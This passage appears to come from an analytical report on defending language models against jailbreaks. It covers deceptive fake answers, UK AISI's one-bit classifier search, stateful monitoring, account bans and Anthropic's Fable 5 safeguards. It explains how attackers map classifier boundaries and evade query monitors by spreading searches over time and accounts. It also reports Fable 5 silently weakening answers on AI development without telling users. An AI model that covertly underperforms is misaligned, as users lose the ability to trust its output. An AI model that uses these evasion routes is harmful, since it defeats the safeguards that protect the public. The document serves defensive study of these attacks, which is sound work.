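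Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals guide attackers. In a test of PAIR against an input filter, 12% of attacks had succeeded after the first step and 100% after the fifth. However, these figures appear to count only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the total would have to reach 100%. Most of the successes came after the first step, but it is unclear how much the refusals contributed because the test included no comparison with an attacker who received no feedback.

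On one of the test sets, 69% of ProAct's successes came from an attack stopping early because its judge had accepted a fake. An attacker could therefore regain some effectiveness by continuing after the first apparent success. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the deception. They did test a more capable judge, based on GPT-5, which gave 100 fakes an average of 4.52 out of 5 for compliance, so a better model alone wouldn't keep the attacker from being fooled.

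An attacker who expects fakes would have to check the answers. A chemist may be able to do that in a minute, but a beginner might be unable to tell a real method from an invented one, and would waste time and materials on the fake. Deception should therefore work best against amateurs, who are also the main people Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop. It would work less well if the fakes had a recognisable style. ProAct's most common fakes used only five kinds of encoding, and an attacker who noticed this could treat each one as a refusal, which would restore the one bit of feedback that the defence was meant to remove.

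In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 related defences against attackers who knew what to expect. The attacks were tailored to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. None of the 12 takes a vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt, as SmoothLLM does, so the result doesn't directly concern SmoothLLM. But two of them, both meant to detect prompt injection, depend on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

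One of the two, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a secret harmless one. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the cause is probably an instruction planted in the text it was reading. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this test, and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues gave it full details of the design. The difference is a rare direct measurement of how much secrecy helps, and here secrecy stopped about one attack in five. The other defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret key, and the attack got past it every time.

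The effect is larger for honeypots, which are decoy computers that security teams set up to attract intruders. Some intruders are now AI agents. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one such agent correctly identified common honeypots 19% of the time, and 97% once its instructions included the clues to look for. This suggests that deception can work very well until attackers learn to recognise it, and they can share that knowledge as easily as they share jailbreaks.

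Some designers aim for less than defeating the attack. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) offers a suspicious user harmless bait over several turns to find out what the user really wants before deciding how to respond. In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure how often their system misleads attackers and how much of the attackers' resources it uses up. Those measurements suit deception better than a success rate, since a decoy that an attacker eventually recognises may still have wasted days of their time.

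Fake answers add little computation, because most requests never trigger them. ProAct added an average of 374 input tokens and about three output tokens to a harmless request, far fewer than the output filter Zhao and colleagues compared it with. It also didn't change the models' scores on a standard instruction-following test. But that test consists of ordinary tasks that a model has little reason to refuse, so it provides almost no evidence about how ProAct affects people whose harmless requests look dangerous.

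Those people would be much worse off with a fake answer than with a refusal. A chemist can rephrase a refused question or look elsewhere, but may act on a convincing fake. A product that silently weakens its answers creates a similar risk. A developer could limit the harm by sending fakes only to accounts with a long record of suspicious requests, though by then the attacker would have learned a good deal from ordinary refusals.

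## Monitoring sessions and accounts: what UK AISI's test of one-bit feedback implies

An account's record of suspicious requests can be used to decide who receives a fake answer, and it may also be the clearest sign that someone is mapping a classifier. In February 2026, UK AISI published an attack that learned from each query only whether the pipeline had blocked it. The attack beat classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it needed hundreds of thousands of queries, which UK AISI sent from accounts exempt from bans.

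### A universal jailbreak for $330

Davies and colleagues used an automated search that adjusted its text according to whether the classifier blocked each attempt. In November 2025, they ran it against the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5's input classifier. They then tried the resulting text on questions about biological weapons that they had not used in the search.

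| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score before the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details an answer contained. With basic extra prompting, the average for Constitutional Classifiers rose to 68%. The best score per question rose to 80.4%, still within 50 queries, although each attempt now used several of them. The averages leave out empty replies, so they overstate how useful a typical attempt was.

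Both jailbreaks were universal, so an attacker would need to run the search only once. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme.

The attack was much harder to develop than to run. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, UK AISI's summary of the work, developing the attack took months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. UK AISI withheld some details and told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it and added defences against it, though UK AISI gives no figures for how well these work.

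The test does not show how much two of the other designs would have helped. Davies and colleagues used a simple human-found jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals so that the search could concentrate on the classifier, which meant that each bit of feedback was the classifier's verdict. If a refusal by the model had looked the same as a block by the classifier, some of those bits would have been misleading, and the search might have taken longer. The researchers also did not test classifiers whose verdicts are highly random.

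### From single requests to patterns

The search against Anthropic's classifiers cost about a twentieth of a cent per query, far less than the one cent assumed in earlier examples. At that price, money hardly limits an attacker, but more queries still give the provider more chances to notice the attack.

A better classifier might not stop the attack, because it would still have a boundary for the search to find. AISI doubts that developers can solve the problem just by improving their classifiers, and recommends adding batch-level monitoring.

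A classifier that is harder to beat still makes monitoring easier, because it should generally force an attacker to send more queries and so leave more evidence. When Davies and colleagues attacked a simple classifier, a small OpenAI model with written instructions, each search took about 25,000 to 30,000 queries. Attacking Anthropic's classifiers took more than 20 times as many, though the two tests differed in other ways.

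A monitor can combine evidence such as how often the classifiers flag an account, long series of nearly identical requests, and signs that several accounts belong to the same person. It can also save suspicious traffic for slower review by people or a larger model. Davies and colleagues suggest that providers borrow this mix of immediate and later checks from cybersecurity, where defenders accept that some attacks will get through.

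OpenAI and Anthropic now make similar cases for monitoring. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that checking single requests can miss risks such as repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a provider can't detect it by analysing and then discarding each exchange.

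### Counting flags without banning the biggest customers

A fixed limit on flags works badly because honest customers send very different numbers of requests. Anthropic's latest published classifiers refused about one request in 2,000 in ordinary traffic. At that rate, someone who sends 50 requests a day would take 11 years to collect 100 flags, while a company that sends a million a day would take less than five hours.

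The monitor could instead track the share of an account's requests that are flagged. If half of an attacker's requests are flagged, the attacker's rate is 1,000 times the average, which is easy to notice. The attacker can lower the rate by adding harmless requests, but a search that raised 330,000 flags would need 660 million requests in total to match the average. That would cost about $330,000 at the price UK AISI paid.

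Some honest users have requests blocked far more often than average. Anthropic's first-generation classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. If a monitor had to tolerate an honest account with a rate that high, an attacker could stay below the limit by sending about 1.3 million requests, which would cost less than $700. A limit on the block rate therefore needs to reflect what the customer normally does, and is much more useful for monitoring a bank's account than a chemistry laboratory's.

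### Near-identical requests: lessons from image classifiers

Researchers started working on this problem with image classifiers, which attackers can also map from yes-or-no verdicts by sending long series of similar pictures. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting attacks in progress by looking for such series, instead of trying to recognise each bad picture.

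Their method, called stateful detection because it keeps a record of earlier queries, first turns each picture into a list of numbers, h(x), so that similar pictures get similar lists. It then compares each new picture with the 50 most similar ones from the same account, x₁ to x₅₀, and calculates the average distance:

D(x) = (1/50) Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖

If D(x) falls below a limit, the system bans the account. An honest user's pictures should usually differ enough to keep this average above the limit.

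*Blacklight* (2020), which describes a later system, identifies two weaknesses in the method. The program that turns pictures into numbers was so complex to train that Chen and colleagues had used the method only on small datasets. Comparing pictures also took so much computation that the system cleared its records after each detection. The system therefore caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker could continue from other accounts.

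Blacklight replaced the lists of numbers with short fingerprints that are quick to compare. It kept one record for all users, so attackers could no longer clear their history by switching accounts, and it rejected suspicious queries instead of banning anyone. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that Blacklight reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%.

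But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) later examined several systems of this kind, including both of these, and concluded that they were not yet secure. The difficulty is deciding how similar is too similar. An attacker can evade a system that flags only very similar queries by making each query a little more different from the last, but a system that flags looser matches also catches honest users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical but innocent.

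The security-camera problem is worse for language models because a company's app typically sends the same long instructions with every request and changes only a few lines at the end. Much of the app's ordinary traffic therefore consists of near-duplicates. A monitor could ignore the repeated part, or compare only requests that the classifiers have flagged. Comparing only flagged requests would also take less computation, since classifiers rarely flag ordinary traffic.

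Another approach, boundary detection, looks for queries that the classifier finds hard to decide. For an image classifier, these are queries whose two most likely labels have almost the same probability. For a guardrail, they would be queries that score close to the blocking threshold. The provider sees these scores even though it hides them from the attacker, so it could spot an account with an unusual number of borderline scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* warns that an attacker whose queries are already this close to the boundary has probably almost succeeded, so a monitor based on this evidence would have to act quickly.

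None of these results gives a detection rate for language models. Pictures and text differ in what counts as a small change, and UK AISI did not design its search to avoid a monitor that looks for similar requests. The history still suggests that any such monitor needs testing against attackers who know about it.

### Why the search might need 3,300 accounts

Banning accounts could make an attack harder by forcing the attacker to use many of them. Suppose that half of the 660,000 queries to Anthropic's classifiers had raised a flag, and that Anthropic banned each account after 100 flags. The attacker would have collected 330,000 flags and needed 3,300 accounts. The flag rate and the ban threshold are invented for this example.

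An attacker who sends N queries, of which a share s raise flags, needs N × s / B accounts if each account is banned after B flags. Linking accounts can raise that number. If the ban threshold is 100 flags and the monitor links accounts in groups of ten, adding up the flags for each group, then ten accounts share a single allowance of 100 flags and the attacker needs ten times as many accounts.

| Flags before a ban | Accounts needed without linking | Accounts needed if flags are counted in groups of ten |
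|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33,000 | 330,000 |
| 100 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 330 |

The right-hand column assumes that the attacker can't avoid the links. Someone who knew which accounts the monitor had connected could use just one from each group, and would again need 3,300 accounts. The protection therefore depends on how many separate identities the attacker can present. At $1 each, 3,300 identities add $3,300 to a search that otherwise costs $330, and at $50 each they add $165,000.

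The other layers also affect how many accounts an attacker needs. Under the same assumptions, Davies and colleagues would have used up only 125 to 150 accounts in the 25,000 to 30,000 queries they needed to beat the simple classifier. Randomised verdicts that doubled the number of queries needed against Anthropic's classifiers would raise the total from 3,300 accounts to 6,600. Randomisation that barely raises an attacker's bill could therefore be worth more if it also forced the attacker to find thousands of new identities.

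### Bans and identity checks

Anthropic and OpenAI both ban accounts. Anthropic banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 and another 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). These totals cover every kind of violation of its usage policy, so they don't show how many accounts were probing its classifiers. UK AISI says that repeated flags on a standard OpenAI account would probably have led to a ban.

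A ban does little if the same person can open another account in a few minutes. In April 2026, TechRadar reported that Anthropic was introducing identity checks for certain capabilities and as part of routine "platform integrity checks". Anthropic said the checks were partly meant to prevent abuse and enforce its policies. Users have to show an original government document such as a passport, not a photocopy, screenshot, digital licence or student card.

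An identity check could make linking accounts much more reliable, because someone who shows the same passport twice connects the two accounts, whereas a new email address is easy to get. Requiring a passport would also probably make 3,300 identities far more expensive than 3,300 email addresses. However, Anthropic began by checking identity for only a few uses, and an attacker could look for access that doesn't require a check.

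An attacker could also use someone else's account. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers. Such an account has already passed any checks, and a large company's normal traffic can hide many requests. Anthropic's monitoring therefore looks for signs of stolen customer credentials, as well as for attempts to develop weapons.

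Identity checks also raise privacy concerns for honest users. According to TechRadar, some worried that Anthropic might store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic denies this and says that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies, and that contracts limit what Anthropic's partners may do with them.

### Who keeps the last 30 days

A monitor can compare requests only if someone keeps them. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These can include prompts, answers and records derived from them, such as classifier results. Approved business customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and answers out of the logs.

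In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customers' prompts and answers on its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days. Many businesses objected, especially those in regulated industries. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft restricted their own use of the models. In September, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models until it had a replacement ready.

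An early version of that replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, became available in November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that it still requires 30 days of records, but customers can keep them in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the records for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds a problem, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't read the conversations.

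OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert, and can use these to decide whether to act. It reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read the requests its classifiers flag.

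These arrangements work well when someone has stolen a company's credentials, because the company's own security team can see what the thief was doing. They work less well for the provider when the customer is dishonest, because that customer would learn from detailed alerts which conversations looked suspicious, much as an attacker learns from an informative refusal which layer to work on. The provider would also have to decide on a ban without reading the evidence.

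Separate storage may also make it harder to link an attacker's activity across customers. If an attacker used stolen accounts at five companies, each company would hold a fifth of the evidence. The provider could still notice five similar alerts at about the same time, but comparing the text would require access to all five stores. Flag counts are less of a problem because they contain no customer text and the provider could keep them longer than the conversations.

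### Fast searches, slow searches and attacks from elsewhere

Monitoring also has to be quick. Davies and colleagues report testing GPT-5's classifier on 6–7 November 2025. If the whole search took place on those two days, it averaged more than four queries a second. An attacker could finish such a search within the seven days that OpenAI usually gives organisations to correct risky use of GPT-5, unless OpenAI acted sooner on traffic this unusual. Occasional scans can stop a two-day search only if one happens early enough.

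A patient attacker can instead spread the search over months. Suppose the monitor bans an account for 100 flags in any 30 days. Each account can then collect 99 flags every 30 days indefinitely. Collecting the 330,000 flags in the earlier example would take about 1,000 days with 100 accounts, or about 100 days with 1,000 accounts. Applying the same limit over 90 days would triple both times.

Delay helps the defender even without a ban, because the developer may retrain the classifier before the search ends, which would make some of the attacker's knowledge outdated.

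Monitoring is weakest against attacks prepared on another system. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their method could not, by definition, detect an attack developed without querying the target. The transfer attack on FAR.AI's pipeline sent about 40 queries for each harmful request. Even if every query raised a flag, an attacker could try two requests before reaching a limit of 100 flags. Someone who receives a finished universal jailbreak from another person could also try harmful requests before reaching that limit.

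Later review can still limit the damage. If reviewers find a working jailbreak in the records, the developer can block it on all accounts and look for others who used it. But the developer can't take back an answer that a user has already received.

### Wrongful bans and missing detection rates

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate monitor can ban mostly honest people. Suppose ten of 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, and a monitor flags nine of them but also wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. It would flag about 109 accounts, about 100 of them honest. People could review 109 accounts before anyone lost access, which is a strong argument for delayed review. Under the new retention systems, however, the reviewers would often have to be the customer's own staff.

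Appeals reveal only some wrongful bans. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. About 36,000 of those bans led to an appeal, and Anthropic reversed 1,500, or 4% of appeals and 0.14% of bans. The true share of wrongful bans could be higher, since some honest users probably gave up or went to a competitor instead of appealing.

Neither company appears to have published the share of attacks that its monitoring detects. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts, but we can't tell from that count how many it missed. We can't estimate the share from UK AISI's test either, because the test accounts were exempt from bans.

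UK AISI or another approved tester could measure this by repeating the search from ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who run the monitoring. The tester would record how many queries each account sent before it was banned, how many accounts the search used in total, and whether the monitor linked them. The provider would also need to report how many legitimate accounts the same settings would have banned, because a monitor can catch every attacker if it bans enough customers.

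## Claude Fable 5: hidden and visible safeguards in a public product

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with two kinds of safeguard. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answered it and the user saw a notice. If a request concerned the development of leading AI models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weaker answer without notifying the user. Anthropic dropped this hidden safeguard within two days, after AI researchers objected. It kept the visible safeguards, which users can probe, and set their boundary so cautiously that they also flagged many harmless requests.

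### Open fallback and silent weakening

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards, and at launch only vetted partners who defend important software could use it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead. Anthropic told users each time this "fallback" happened, and its early data showed fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions.

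Anthropic left the safeguard on AI development out of the announcement and disclosed it only in the system card, a 319-page report on the model's abilities and risks. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard covered requests about building the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

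The passage gave three examples of how this could work. Anthropic could change the user's prompt before it reached the model. It could add a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's activations, and so its behaviour, in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. Whichever method Anthropic used, the user would get what looked like an ordinary reply from Fable 5.

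Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, and 0.1% of them sent all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received. They probably sent more traffic than average, which would make the share smaller.

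### How many answers it takes to notice

An attacker who sees a fallback notice knows immediately that a classifier has flagged the request. With silent weakening, every request seems to succeed, so the attacker has to judge whether the answer is worse than it should be. A single answer is rarely enough to tell, because an unrestricted model also makes mistakes.

Suppose someone compares Fable 5's success rate on a suspect subject, p₂, with its rate on an equally hard subject that the safeguard doesn't cover, p₁. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. The number of answers they need on each subject is roughly

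n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the safeguard lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%, testers need about 86 answers on each subject to detect it. If it lowers the rate only to 75%, they need about 1,190. They need only one answer to detect a visible fallback. The developer can therefore make the weakening hard to notice by making it slight, but then a competitor still gets most of the help.

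Finding two equally hard subjects would also take some skill, since outsiders couldn't run Mythos 5 to see the unweakened model's answers. But Anthropic was trying to hinder AI developers, who compare models' abilities as part of their job. A hidden loss of quality, like ProAct's fake answers, would probably work best against amateurs.

The weakening can also be detectable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports, in a section on the model's welfare, that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. A user who saw a model fail repeatedly on one subject might well have suspected interference. The version Anthropic launched did not increase the signs of distress that Anthropic was tracking.

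It is unclear whether probing would have exposed the safeguard, because people learned about it from the system card, and criticism began within hours of the release. From the card, they knew which subject to be suspicious of but not which answers Fable 5 had weakened, so a competitor would still have had to make the comparison. Anthropic withdrew the safeguard before anyone had much time to try.

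### The argument for hiding it

Anthropic explained its choice in a statement to developers, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

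If a visible safeguard covers only requests plainly about designing AI chips, a competitor can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. The developer then has to block a wide area around the subject, including many harmless requests. A user who never sees a notice has no reason to reword anything, so a narrow hidden safeguard may be enough. Anthropic estimates that the hidden safeguard could have wrongly weakened at most 0.03% of traffic, even if all its decisions had been mistakes.

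A narrow, hidden safeguard is weak because it relies on secrecy, contrary to Kerckhoffs' principle. A competitor who learned to recognise weakened answers could probably have avoided it by slightly rewording their prompts.

### What the critics objected to

Honest users couldn't tell when the safeguard had affected them. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned", and that he could no longer trust it in his own field. He found the visible classifiers frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them, and asked why it had not used one for AI research too.

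If an engineer asks Fable 5 for training code and gets code that runs slowly, the cause could be an unclear request, the model's ordinary limits or the safeguard. The engineer might spend days looking for a mistake of their own, and wouldn't know to complain or try another company's model.

Silent weakening would also distort outside tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts, which helps explain the difference. An independent tester could count the same fallbacks. If Fable 5 had silently weakened those answers instead, the tester would have concluded that it was a worse model.

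Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who said that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Making the safeguard visible doesn't address either objection. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered it legitimate for Anthropic to stop others using Fable 5 to develop frontier models, but called the hidden safeguard a serious mistake.

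By June 11, Anthropic had announced that flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". According to Goldman, it also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Any such increase seems not to have lasted. By September, there were few enough false positives in AI development for Anthropic to charge for refusals there. Anthropic gives no figures, so we can't compare the visible safeguard with the hidden one. But after about three months of refinement, the visible safeguard apparently seldom blocked honest users, which weakens the case for hiding it beyond the first few weeks.

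### What users and developers see now

Anthropic's apps display a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model wrote the answer. Developers using the API get a refusal that names a category, unless they have set up a fallback.

Some of Anthropic's advice to honest users is just as useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users who switch back to Fable 5 after a fallback that editing their message before retrying often helps. An attacker trying to learn what triggers a fallback also edits and retries. Honest users need the advice because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a fallback may result from text the user never typed.

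At launch in June, developers had to name the fallback model themselves, and Anthropic supported only a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. They can now let the API choose a model according to the category, or list up to three of their own. Biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic recommends no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, so those requests remain refused. Anthropic also promised in *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that refusals before any output would be free, but refusals in some categories no longer are.

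The explanation that comes with a refusal can vary, and Anthropic tells developers not to build software that depends on its wording. This variation does not hide the classifier, because the category beside the explanation is a fixed label that software can read.

Another change reduces the number of verdicts an attacker can collect from one conversation. After a conversation falls back, the API sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic does this so that customers don't pay for attempts that Fable 5 would predictably decline. An attacker can avoid this routing by leaving automatic fallback off.

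A fallback may still help with account monitoring. Someone who gets a useful answer from Opus has less reason to reword the question than someone who gets a refusal. If honest users reword less, a long series of reworded requests is stronger evidence of an attack.

### A boundary far from the danger

Because users can probe a visible safeguard, Anthropic tries to ensure that the requests it only just allows are of little use to an attacker. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so only those that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

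Suppose a classifier scores an ordinary debugging request at 0.1, a routine search for software flaws at 0.4 and a request for working attack code at 0.9. To get the last request through, an attacker must lower its score by just over 0.1 if the threshold is 0.8, but by more than 0.6 if the threshold is 0.3. An attacker who probes around 0.3 learns how to disguise routine searches, which is of little use. However, the lower threshold also blocks those searches for everyone else.

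After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in June, Anthropic published a longer account of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Type of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
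| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Attackers can learn Anthropic's policy from the list, but Yao and colleagues had already shown that outsiders can learn a service's broad policy with little effort. Attackers still have to query the classifier to find its actual boundary, which the list doesn't show.

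A margin helps most against attacks that lower a request's score slightly. It may do little against a universal jailbreak that makes the classifier misclassify harmful requests altogether, because such an attack can lower their scores by more than the margin.

### How the visible safeguards did in tests

Anthropic says it expects the cybersecurity safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. Tests around the launch roughly matched that expectation. Within a few hours, UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably complete long tasks. These were interim results from testing that was still under way at launch.

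Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about five days applying the one-bit attack by Davies and colleagues to Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable 5's. It found no universal jailbreak, though it had some success with single questions. The result is encouraging, but five days is a short test of an attack that took UK AISI months to develop.

The company had also developed a working attack on an earlier version of the safeguards for one task, exploiting a flaw in the Firefox browser. Adapting the attack to the launch version took five days, but the company could still use the same basic approach. This is a rare indication of how much work an update creates for an attacker.

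A public bounty programme, also on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, drew about 100,000 attempts. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two attacks that worked on individual tasks, both of which were among the simpler tasks. But participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Both restrictions made it harder to learn from refusals, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who can use the API.

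Anthropic's automated attacker had neither restriction. It could run for up to 400 turns, return to an earlier point when a classifier blocked it, and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 57% of a set of short cyber tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. This is the best evidence that Fable 5's visible safeguards can hold up against an attacker who learns from each block, though it comes from only one attacker, which Anthropic built. The test didn't vary the margin's width, so it can't show how much the margin contributed.

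### The Amazon report and the June suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not include specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

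The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same problems, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company was assessing a failure in its own product, although it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

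If Anthropic is right, the wide margin made the bypass look worse than it was. A classifier that blocks many harmless requests will sometimes fail to block one, which does no harm. But to an outsider, that failure looks like any other jailbreak until someone checks what the model provided.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well it handles variations on the technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive, as The Decoder notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

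Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats this verdict but attributes it to Anthropic, so it isn't independent confirmation. In Anthropic's account, the verdict covers both the old and the new safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

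### A narrower margin for biology

In biology, Anthropic first used an even wider margin and then reduced it. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology requests, including everyday health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier.

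In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help with more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology courses. It still falls back to Opus 5 on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

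The change makes it more useful for an attacker to know where the biology classifier's boundary lies. Before August, an attacker who found the boundary could ask about little more than ordinary health matters. The boundary is now closer to dual-use research, so getting slightly past it could help an attacker more. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't say in its announcement how much effort a jailbreak now takes.

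Visible fallbacks also make this kind of correction easier. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and says the reports help it narrow the safeguards, but a biologist whose answer was silently weakened would not have known to report it.

### Grading jailbreaks by what they unlock

The June suspension showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

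Anthropic proposes to score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

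If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique are right, it would presumably score at or near CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

The last criterion, discoverability, credits defences for making reconnaissance difficult. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. UK AISI's one-bit attack concerned biology rather than cybersecurity, but it would have scored low on this criterion while UK AISI kept it confidential. The score would rise once someone published a version that others could easily use, so assessors would have to revisit it.

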